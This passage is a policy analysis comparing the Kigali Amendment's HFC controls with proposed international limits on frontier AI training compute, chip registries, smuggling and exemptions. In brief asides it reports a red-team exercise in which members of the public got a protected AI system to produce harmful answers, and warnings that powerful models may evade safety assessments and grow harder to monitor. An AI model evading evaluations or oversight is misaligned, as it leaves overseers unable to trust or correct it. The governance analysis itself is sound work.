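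Scher and colleagues argue against ignoring old chips, even though factories make more and faster chips every year and today's stock will soon be a small share of the world's computing power. They say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and a small share of a large total can be enough. An estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten supports this. It puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. If 1 per cent of the total went missing, and each of those chips matched an H100, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under an hour and a half and 10²⁷ in 58 days. Real clusters are slower, because chips wait for data from one another, but that would not change the conclusion.

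The 2025 draft agreement therefore counts the stock of chips. Countries would have 120 days to list every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a register, and would update it at least every 90 days. Broken or surplus chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction. This rule is stricter than the Montreal Protocol's treatment of recovered gas, but it makes sense for chips because a supposedly broken chip that someone repairs is as useful as a new one.

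### The case for counting compute

The main advantage of compute is that officials can know the amount before a training run starts. Scher and colleagues say they would rather set limits by capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer can estimate from its plans how many operations a run will use, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips and the running time.

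Compute also leaves physical traces. Chips are expensive, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs thousands of them in one place. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that the number of operations is an objective measure, so governments are less likely to quarrel over whether a developer has exceeded the limit. Arms control has used similar proxies. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which limited the development of larger warheads without anyone judging how dangerous each design was.

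More compute tends to produce more capable models when methods stay the same. Critics cited by Scholefield and colleagues point out that this is an observed pattern rather than a physical law. GWPs are also estimates, but they rest on the physics of how gases absorb heat.

### What a count of training operations misses

Developers can improve a model after its main training. They can train it further on particular tasks, which is why the 2025 draft sets a separate ban at 10²³ operations for models that already exist. They can also let a model work on a problem for longer, as "reasoning" models do, but a cap on training operations does not limit the compute used to run a model.

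Copying is a larger gap in a limit that counts only training. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The owner of a large data centre can run thousands of copies at once without adding to the training total. A government also could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, whereas it can burn a tonne of HFCs and certify that the gas is gone.

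The third difficulty is distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over many small groups of chips in different places, each below the limit. A group of 16 H100s needs two years for 10²⁴ operations, but 100 such groups would need about a week if they lost no time exchanging data. The chips would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices, which a government or a large company could easily afford. In practice, slow connections between sites would delay the run a lot, and the memory limit in the 2025 draft is meant to make such runs harder. But researchers are working to reduce those delays for commercial reasons.

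Supporters of a cap can fairly answer the point about copies by saying that governments should set the cap low enough that nobody trains a dangerous model. That answer was stronger in 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, and said that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. If an existing model turns out to be dangerous, a limit on training comes too late, and governments would also need to monitor how people use their chips.

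### The case for limiting capability

A capability limit would count what governments are worried about. It would not loosen when training methods improved, because the same threshold would apply to a developer that reached it with a tenth of the compute. It would also cover gains from further training and longer running times, if testers allowed for them.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the basis, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give it a passage, record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next, and calculate:

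Perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of those probabilities

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This is as if the model had chosen each word from four equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that developers could not go below without showing that their safeguards were good enough.

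One advantage of perplexity over most tests of ability is that developers can track it during training, so they could stop a run when it reached the agreed figure. OpenAI has begun publishing its own results to help establish a shared measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for such measures in an essay on 22 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

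Perplexity would need much work before a treaty could use it as a unit, however. A model's score depends on the passage, so every country would have to use the same texts. Those texts would have to be secret, because a model trained on them would get a falsely low score. Models also split text into pieces of different sizes, which makes raw scores hard to compare. Further training can make a model much better at programming or chemistry without improving its perplexity on ordinary prose. Nobody has established the perplexity at which models become dangerous. OpenAI sells models that such a standard would govern, so governments would also want someone else to check the measurements.

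Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid some of these faults but have others. Scholefield and colleagues describe the field as immature: a small change in a question's wording can change the result, and no one can list every way a model might cause harm. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that officials learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but a model that answers them well may still be of little help to a beginner. He suggests settling the matter with trials, such as giving the model to some non-experts but not others and comparing how far they get.

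Such trials are slow, so it matters a lot who has to supply the evidence. Ambiguous results will let most models through if governments must prove a model dangerous before they can stop it, but will hold up many harmless ones if developers must prove a model safe. HFC limits avoid this problem because nobody has to prove that a particular cylinder will leak.

A treaty would also need a second source for the figures countries report. For trade in HFCs, the Ozone Secretariat can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. An AI test result would have no second source unless foreign inspectors ran the test themselves, and they would need access to a model that its developer regards as a trade secret and its government may regard as a military secret.

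The abilities that matter most are the hardest to test. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test for that. Their draft therefore treats any unauthorised development above its compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Using tests to correct a compute cap

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Compute would remain the trigger, and broad capability tests would show when the cap was out of date. If reaching a given set of scores took 10²⁴ operations last year and takes 2.5 × 10²³ this year, methods have become four times as efficient, and an expert panel would divide the cap by four. Compute would then have something like a GWP, updated after every review.

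Tests can do this fairly well, because officials would only have to decide whether a model matches an older one that used more compute, not whether it is dangerous. The reviews would have to be frequent. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal for revisions as often as every couple of months, while the Kigali parties have kept values from 2007.

The panel could only correct for methods it knew about. A company that kept a better method secret would have more effective compute than the panel assumed, so it would have a strong incentive not to disclose it. Under the 2025 draft, inspectors would see the training code for every declared run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, which would reveal some of these methods but not those in smaller or hidden runs. Because some methods would remain unknown and the tests are imprecise, the panel would have to set the cap well below the level it believed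 to be safe.

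## Setting baselines, groups and cuts for AI

Once governments have chosen a unit, they must decide how much of it each country may use. The Kigali Amendment sets each country's limit as a percentage of what that country used in the past. Most published proposals for AI would give every country the same limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations anywhere. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed also set thresholds for each model rather than each country.

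### National baselines or one threshold

HFC emissions add up, and a tonne that leaks in Mali warms the planet as much as a tonne that leaks in the United States, so governments can share out the cuts however they like. Scher and colleagues fear a different kind of harm, in which one developer somewhere builds an AI that people can't control. A single large training run may be enough to create that danger, even though a thousand small runs don't add up to it.

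National percentages deal with this badly. For example, a treaty could cut three countries' stocks of AI chips to 15 per cent of their baselines, Kigali's final level for developed countries. The last column shows how long the remaining chips, at full speed, would take to perform 10²⁷ operations, the highest threshold among the proposed bans on training.

| Country | Baseline (H100-equivalents) | Allowed after the cut | Time to perform 10²⁷ operations |
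|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 11 weeks |
| B | 300,000 | 45,000 | 37 weeks |
| C | 10,000 | 1,500 | 21 years |

Country A gives up 850,000 chips and can still finish such a run in under three months. Country C gives up 8,500, but it would have needed more than three years for the same run even with all its chips.

Baselines also reward whoever bought the most chips before the treaty. The three countries would stay in the ratio 100 to 30 to 1, and a country that started with no chips would be allowed none. Kigali raised latecomers' baselines by counting part of their past HCFC use, but a country without AI chips has no older technology to count. China and most developing countries would have good reason to object.

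A single threshold favours countries that are behind. With 1,000 H100s, which cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, a country could train a model at the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days. Country A could train about 31,000 such models a year and run far more copies of them, but it could not train a larger one. The leading country would object, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead under their agreement.

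Past training would still give companies an advantage under the threshold, because the draft lets them go on running the models they already have. A company that completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations the day before the ban could keep that model, while a rival that was a month behind could not legally train one on the same scale. Companies would therefore want to finish their largest runs while diplomats were still negotiating.

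The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used both methods. It limited every navy's battleships to 35,000 tons each. It also allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, but Japan only 315,000. Many Japanese officers resented the lower total, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. By then several parties had broken the treaty, in spirit or outright, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

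An AI treaty could likewise set one limit for every training run and a ceiling on each country's chips. The ceilings would help with harms that add up, such as job losses or fraud by large numbers of AI agents. But they would also lead countries to argue over ratios, which a single limit on training runs would not, so a drafter who mainly fears one dangerous model should leave the ceilings out.

### Baseline years when computing power grows fast

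If governments do want national ceilings, they have to choose the years from which to calculate them. Kigali averages three years of HFC use and adds a credit for HCFCs. Without the credit, a country whose use multiplies by g every year has a baseline equal to this share of what it would use the year after:

Baseline ÷ next year's use = (1/g + 1/g² + 1/g³) ÷ 3

HFC use was growing by about 12 per cent a year in 2016. At that rate, g is 1.12 and the baseline is 80 per cent of the next year's use. AI computing power grows much faster, because companies buy more chips every year and each generation of chips is faster. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the baseline is (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064) ÷ 3, or 21 per cent of the next year's computing power. The table also shows a 4-fold rate. Both AI rates are illustrative, because growth differs between countries and from year to year.

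| Yearly growth | Baseline as a share of use one year later | Two years later | Effect of moving the three years four years later | Share of the baseline that comes from its last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 per cent | 80% | 71% | 1.6 times larger | 37% |
| 2.5-fold | 21% | 8% | 39 times larger | 64% |
| 4-fold | 11% | 3% | 256 times larger | 76% |

Developing countries' HFC freezes come two years after their last baseline year. With 2.5-fold annual growth, an AI freeze on that schedule would require an immediate cut of 92 per cent. Developed countries had six years between their last baseline year and their first HFC limit. With the same gap, an AI limit would be about a 500th of what a country would otherwise be using.

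Governments would not sign that, so they would ask for later baseline years. Kigali's two groups of developing countries have baseline years four years apart. If a country's HFC use grows 12 per cent a year, the later years give it a baseline 1.6 times as large. If stocks grew 2.5-fold a year, the same four-year gap would give two countries with equal stocks today baselines that differ by a factor of 39. Four years of growth at that rate is far from certain, because chip factories and electricity supplies may not keep up. The choice of years would still matter more than any percentage the negotiators later agreed on.

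Countries would also gain more from inflating a baseline for chips than one for HFCs. An extra tonne of HFCs in one baseline year adds only a third of a tonne to the three-year average. A chip bought at the start of the period is in the country's stock in all three years, so it adds a whole chip to the baseline and keeps working afterwards. Barnett warns that states expecting limits may stockpile chips even if this doesn't raise their baseline, to keep some unmonitored capacity.

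A better method is to count the chips each country held on a date that has already passed when governments announce it. No country could then buy chips to raise its count, and the few companies that make advanced chips could supply sales records to check the claims. The date would have to be recent, because a country whose stock grows 2.5-fold a year adds about 8 per cent a month. A count six months old at signing would be only 63 per cent of that country's current stock. Negotiators could allow for this by setting the first limit at, for example, 158 per cent of the count, which would match what the country held at signing.

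### Which countries could have more time

Kigali gives developing countries their first HFC limits five or nine years after developed countries. The United States' lead over China in AI is much shorter. Finke estimates it at around seven months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Giving China even one extra year would probably let Chinese companies overtake American ones.

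The two countries would therefore need the same start date. China has had the later deadlines of a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, so it would be giving up an advantage it is used to. In return, Scher and colleagues propose giving China equal standing with the United States on the small council that would govern the agreement, which other powerful states could join later.

One possible reason to give everyone else extra time is that a country with few chips is not yet dangerous. That reasoning holds only if the limit on training is high. A country with 1,000 H100s would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so under a ban at that level a few years' delay would do no harm. Under a ban at 10²⁴, the same country could break the limit in 12 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably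 catch up within a couple of years.

Countries have a stronger claim to extra time for the paperwork. A small government may need years to set up a register of chips and train inspectors. The Kigali Amendment gave developing countries up to two more years to start licensing HFCs. An AI treaty could similarly give small governments extra time, money and help, and still apply the ban on large training runs from the first day. Extra time should depend on the number of chips in the country, recounted every year, so that a country loses it automatically when its count passes the threshold. Some countries would stay just below the threshold on purpose, which would serve the aim of keeping large clusters out of places without inspectors.

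States that host data centres for foreign companies need the same dates as the countries their customers come from. If a host had two more years, companies would move their largest runs there, and the host would gain customers by delaying. The treaty would also have to specify which country these chips are counted under. Counting them where they are located is simplest for inspectors, who need the host's permission to enter. But with national ceilings, this would give the host credit for chips that a foreign company controls and could remove.

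The harder problem is whether a leader would let a rival catch up. Under Kigali, the United States lost very little when India got a later deadline for air conditioners. In AI, the two leading powers are competing for military and economic advantage. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, also says that democratic countries must keep the lead over China, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

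Scher and colleagues reply that a lead is worth little if the race ends in human extinction, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this should persuade both governments to stop. The argument depends on leaders believing the estimate. Finke assumes they would see AI as their predecessors saw nuclear war in the 1960s, and suggests that states that see such a danger accept intrusive inspections they would otherwise refuse. Neither government has yet acted as if it believes the danger is that great. A deal on equal terms is more likely while the gap is small, because the leader then has less to give up.

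### Fixed dates or triggers

Kigali's cuts come roughly every five years, as do TEAP's reviews of the alternatives. AI methods improve too quickly for a five-year schedule. Even at the slowest published rate of efficiency gains, a cap would have to fall to a third of its previous level each year to keep capability constant. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would be 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and about 4 × 10²¹ after five, the point at which a Group 1 country under Kigali makes its first cut, of 10 per cent. That last figure for the cap is below the 10²² operations at which Scher and colleagues would start supervising, so the supervision threshold would have to fall as well.

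The rate can also change faster than a timetable allows for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work.

With a trigger, a rule takes effect when a measurement reaches a set level, rather than on a set date. Kigali's own trigger, the growth threshold for postponing Group 2's freeze, never had a number. A workable trigger for AI would need an agreed test, a passing score, someone independent to run the test, and a consequence that follows without another vote. For instance, once any model passed a set test of AI research ability, its developer could not begin a larger training run until evaluators had confirmed that certain safeguards were in place.

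Amodei's checkpoints follow this pattern. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. He also suggests limiting training compute, but thinks companies could get around such limits more easily than behavioural tests. Governments could still pair checkpoints with a compute cap, since officials can apply it before a training run starts.

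Safety tests are the weaker half of this arrangement. Finke describes an experiment in which hired testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. No tester succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have allowed the system. NDTV Profit reports Amodei's own warning that powerful models may evade assessments.

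Triggers also give companies little notice. A refrigerant maker already knows its 2045 limit, but under triggers a company building a data centre would not know whether it could train AI there. The best arrangement is probably a default timetable of yearly cuts, with triggers that can bring a cut forward. Postponing a cut would need a vote, so a disputed or badly run test could not loosen the limits by itself.

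### Recent calls to slow down

The leaders of the main AI companies moved towards triggers and waiting periods in late 2026. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He asked Congress to let the US government halt development of dangerous models. He also wants a 60-to-90-day wait before developers may use their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

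Hours later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their proposal for capability limits, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes as flexible. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also expects periods when it will have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further.

Anthropic's delay is a small test of what a company will give up. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead. The company moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety and related work, but smaller research runs continue, so it will make up some of the lost time. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, so investors did not seem to mind. A binding limit lasting years would require a company to give up far more.

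Campaigners and some politicians want more than a slowdown. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments on 23 September not to wait for another warning. A day later, in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

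Governments have agreed to much less. In September Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the September measures have no verification or enforcement and don't restrain either country. It compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which can come before limits but don't replace them.

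### A pause or a phase-down

A phase-down starts with limits that are easy to meet. For HFCs, generous limits in the first decade allow some extra warming, but later cuts still prevent the rest. If an AI treaty began with generous limits, a company could train a dangerous model in the second year, and later cuts would not undo it. Barnett rates the development or release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse.

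Scher and colleagues propose a long halt, possibly lasting decades. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make a very capable AI reliably follow human intentions. Some researchers hope that AI could do this safety work quickly enough for a short pause to suffice. Scher and colleagues respond that an AI capable of solving the problem might already be unsafe, and that a weaker one might not solve it.

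Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that it would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes companies can build it safely. His objection is strongest against a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues agree that the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone, so they want a pause that covers everyone.

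Even people who want a full halt have a practical reason to proceed in steps, because governments can't verify a halt until they have registers, inspectors and some experience of working together. Scher and colleagues therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, and they admit that the political will for their full agreement does not exist. Amodei's plan for international cooperation also goes in steps, with the easiest first, as with CFCs. Its four levels are bans on uses such as biological weapons, mandatory safety assessments, limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the overall pace of AI development.

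Companies also propose gradual national rules. Amodei writes that Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025 because detailed rules written too early could have missed the real risks. By June 2026 the company wanted stricter duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal includes reviewing these criteria at least yearly and later replacing the compute threshold with one based on capability.

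The case for a pause is strongest for training and the case for gradual steps is strongest for administration, so a treaty could phase in registers, inspections and reports over several years but cap the largest training runs from the start. The cap could begin near the size companies have already reached and fall each year. Companies would keep their current models but have little room for a sudden jump. The cap would be hard to verify in its first years, so it would work only if inspections began with the largest data centres.

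### Loosening and ending the limits

The Kigali Amendment has no plan for lifting its limits, because its final caps, at 15 or 20 per cent of each country's baseline, are meant to be permanent. Most people who propose AI limits want to lift them once development is safe. Finke surveyed arms and environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit rules mainly cover a single country that wants to leave.

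Finke calls any condition for raising a compute limit a relaxation condition, and grades seven of them on four qualities. The first two are accuracy, meaning that the condition tracks the real risk, and verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell when a country has met it. The other two are how much freedom the condition leaves to governments and whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

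| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
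| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | – | – | High | Medium |

Safety progress is the only option with a high grade for accuracy, but researchers don't agree on how much is enough. Scher and colleagues suggest a safety research field with years of successes and expert agreement that its methods work. An absence of incidents is easier to check but also easier to manipulate, since anyone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident. It is also weak evidence of how safe AI would be without the limits.

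Finke therefore recommends a temporary agreement. A new organisation would spend five years writing the conditions for loosening the limits. These conditions would have to cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention, which committed countries to study the ozone layer before they agreed to any cuts, but the AI limits would already apply during the study.

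The weakness of this plan is that, if an extension needs everyone's consent, any government that wants to resume the race can let the limits lapse by refusing. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until the danger had passed, so a deadlock would leave them in place, and governments that wanted to lift them would have to persuade the others. That is the safer default when the harm can't be undone, but governments would have to sign without knowing when the limits would end. Finke mentions a compromise in which a named subset of countries could approve the next phase.

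Finke would also let a country withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events, mainly in case a state outside the agreement starts to catch up. Finke would leave the clause out if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Four months matches the fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far, but it is short for a treaty whose members already own large numbers of chips. A country that secretly started a run of 10²⁷ operations on 100,000 H100s on the day it gave notice could finish it in 117 days, just before the notice expired.

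The first increase in a limit would be risky too, because companies will have found better training methods while the limit was in force. Suppose governments capped training at 10²⁴ operations for five years while methods became three times as efficient each year, and then raised the cap to 10²⁵. Developers could then train models that would have needed 2,430 times the original cap with the methods available when it was set. Officials would need to test the models companies were already training under the old limit before deciding how far to raise it.

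## Licences, exemptions and non-party trade for AI chips

A limit on AI compute would fail if companies could move chips without a record, label any project as medical research, or rent computing power in a country that had not signed. The Kigali Amendment guards against similar evasions with trade licences, a narrow exemption for hot countries and a ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the treaty. Licensing should be the easiest of these rules to apply to AI, because officials can count chips individually.

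### One chip from factory to data centre

Very few companies make advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. By contrast, 52 countries reported exports of chemicals under the Montreal Protocol in 2024.

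Someone could keep a record at every stage of a chip's life:

| Stage | Who has the chip | What they could record | Who could license or check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | TSMC | Working chips, with a serial number for each | Taiwan's authorities |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC or a specialist packager | Chips that passed and chips scrapped | The packager's government, using memory makers' sales figures |
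| Server assembly | Server manufacturer | Which chips are in which server | The manufacturer's government |
| Export and import | Seller, shipper and buyer | Both licences, the route and the delivery | Customs officers in both countries |
| Installation and use | Data centre | Location, owner and customers | The host government and treaty inspectors |
| Resale or disposal | New owner or recycler | The transfer, or proof of destruction | The host government and treaty inspectors |

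Suppose a packager reports 10,000 finished chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but the memory makers say they sold it 1 million gigabytes for the order. That is enough for 12,500 chips, so the packager must explain what happened to the memory for the other 2,500. If data centres later register only 9,400 of the 10,000 chips, officials can look up the serial numbers of the missing 600 and question the last recorded holder of each. They can't trace missing HFC-134a this way, because one tonne of the gas can't be told apart from another.

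Governments would need these records much sooner than they need figures on HFCs. Under Kigali, the parties might not act on an excess shipment until 20 months after it arrives. A buyer with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in under four months, so holders would have to report each transfer within days.

The treaty would depend more on Taiwan's factories than on those anywhere else, but China claims the island and would object to its joining as a state. Negotiators would have to find another way to bind TSMC, such as a parallel agreement with Taiwan's authorities.

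### What current rules require

No government yet tracks AI chips through all these stages. The United States has the widest controls, which apply abroad because it claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on its technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, brought in new rules on 19 November 2026.

If a chip designer without BIS approval orders an advanced processor, the manufacturer must already presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the November rule left manufacturers and packagers fewer ways to rebut this presumption.

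Exporters must find out who will use a foreign data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects them to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If a data centre refuses to supply this information, the refusal is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

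None of this shows where a chip is a year after delivery. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to check their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company declarations and signals from the chips as options.

Signal timing can show roughly where a chip is because data can't travel faster than light. In optical fibre it covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because networks also cause delays, and an unplugged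 chip doesn't answer at all. The method also assumes that nobody has copied the chip's secret identification key to a machine near the server.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible now looks weak, although software that a customer runs is easier to disable than a mechanism inside the chip.

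Chip owners who know the inspection schedule could move their chips before inspectors arrive. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) raises this objection to the bill's March 2026 committee version, which refers to "periodic" audits. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason. The bill would also give the government up to a year to introduce the requirement.

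### What smuggling has shown

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2 per cent of the world's stock of frontier AI chips. If each matched an H100 and they all worked together, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in 26 days, enough to reach even the highest threshold proposed for a ban on training. Smuggling that adds 2 per cent to the supply of HFCs adds only roughly 2 per cent to the warming, but smuggling a similar share of chips can defeat a limit on training altogether.

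The number is an estimate of a hidden trade, so it could be much too high or too low. But prosecutions suggest the trade is large. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. At about $31,000 a chip, that sum would buy up to 80,000 H100s, or fewer once the cost of the servers is included.

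Enforcement can be slow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and large Nvidia customer, helped to supply China with restricted chips. Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts sales to named foreign organisations, until 23 November 2026.

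Barnett explains that a treaty would struggle to recover smuggled chips because their sales leave no formal records, such as bank transfers or shipping documents, for investigators to trace. Tracking newly made chips is therefore much easier than finding those already sold, and every year without a registry adds to the number inspectors would have to look for.

Instead of smuggling chips, Chinese companies can legally rent them in another country and use them over the internet. A refrigerant cools only the building it is in, so officials who know where it is can tell who benefits from it. For AI chips, officials also need to know who is using them.

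### Exemptions for medicine, safety research and small systems

Kigali's exemption for hot countries combines a published temperature test, a closed list of countries and machines, separate reporting and four-year terms. The table applies the same pattern to three cases AI negotiators would probably face.

| Possible exemption | Published test | Closed list | Separate report | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
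| Medical research | The model uses only medical or biological data and can't do general tasks | Named institutions and types of model | Data, chips and operations for each project | End of the project |
| Safety research | The work uses existing models and does not make them more capable | Approved laboratories with resident inspectors | Every experiment, including failures | One year |
| Small systems | The owner has fewer than a set number of chips | None | Random inspections | The threshold falls every year |

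Medical research would rarely need an exemption from limits on training, because hospitals mostly run finished models. Scher and colleagues would also allow AI built for one purpose, such as self-driving cars. Large biological models are harder to judge. A model that helps to design medicines may also help someone to design a pathogen, so the test for an exemption would have to examine what the model can do as well as its intended use.

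Safety research has the best claim to an exemption, since most proposed pauses are meant to give researchers time to learn how to control AI. It would also be the easiest exemption to abuse, because methods that make a model more obedient often make it more useful. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and it then became one of the techniques behind commercial chatbots. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that supervised training uses only methods on an approved list. An exemption that let researchers train a more capable model would permit what the treaty bans, though they may reasonably object that they can't learn how such a model fails by studying older ones.

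An exemption for small systems looks simplest because the test is a number. The United States included one in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have let a buyer in most countries receive up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. That many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a week, an amount of computation that Scher and colleagues would ban outright. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule removed the exemption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

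Better training methods would also reduce the number of chips that could safely be exempt. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If methods become three times as efficient each year, about five chips could do the same work after one year, and less than one chip after three. A government would then have to inspect single computers or accept that the exemption covers dangerous work. Kigali's exemption, by contrast, becomes less necessary as technology improves.

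### Keeping an exempted use separate

The refrigerant in an exempted air conditioner cools only the building where it is installed, but a chip can work on a cancer model in the morning and a banned language model in the afternoon. The chip looks the same from outside in both cases. The owner of a finished model can also copy it, and someone else can train the copy for another purpose.

The November rule contains an exemption of this kind. It does not require a licence when Chinese companies use foreign data centres for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. The same chips could train a general AI model. The rule therefore requires a new authorisation if the use changes, but in practice the data centre's operator would have to notice and report the change.

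The rule also exempts companies headquartered in the United States, on weaker grounds. They can receive chips without a licence in five countries where one is otherwise required. In return, they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Monthly reports are far more useful than Kigali's yearly ones, but a company's nationality is a poor test of whether its work is safe.

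An inspector could check an exempt AI project much like an exempted amount of refrigerant, by asking whether the total is plausible. Suppose a laboratory declares a medical model that needs 5 × 10²³ operations and has 1,000 H100s. At full speed, the training would take about six days. Real training is slower and researchers repeat experiments, so three or four weeks would not be suspicious. If the chips ran for six months, the laboratory would have to account for the rest of the time. Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work and compare the results, one of the methods that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

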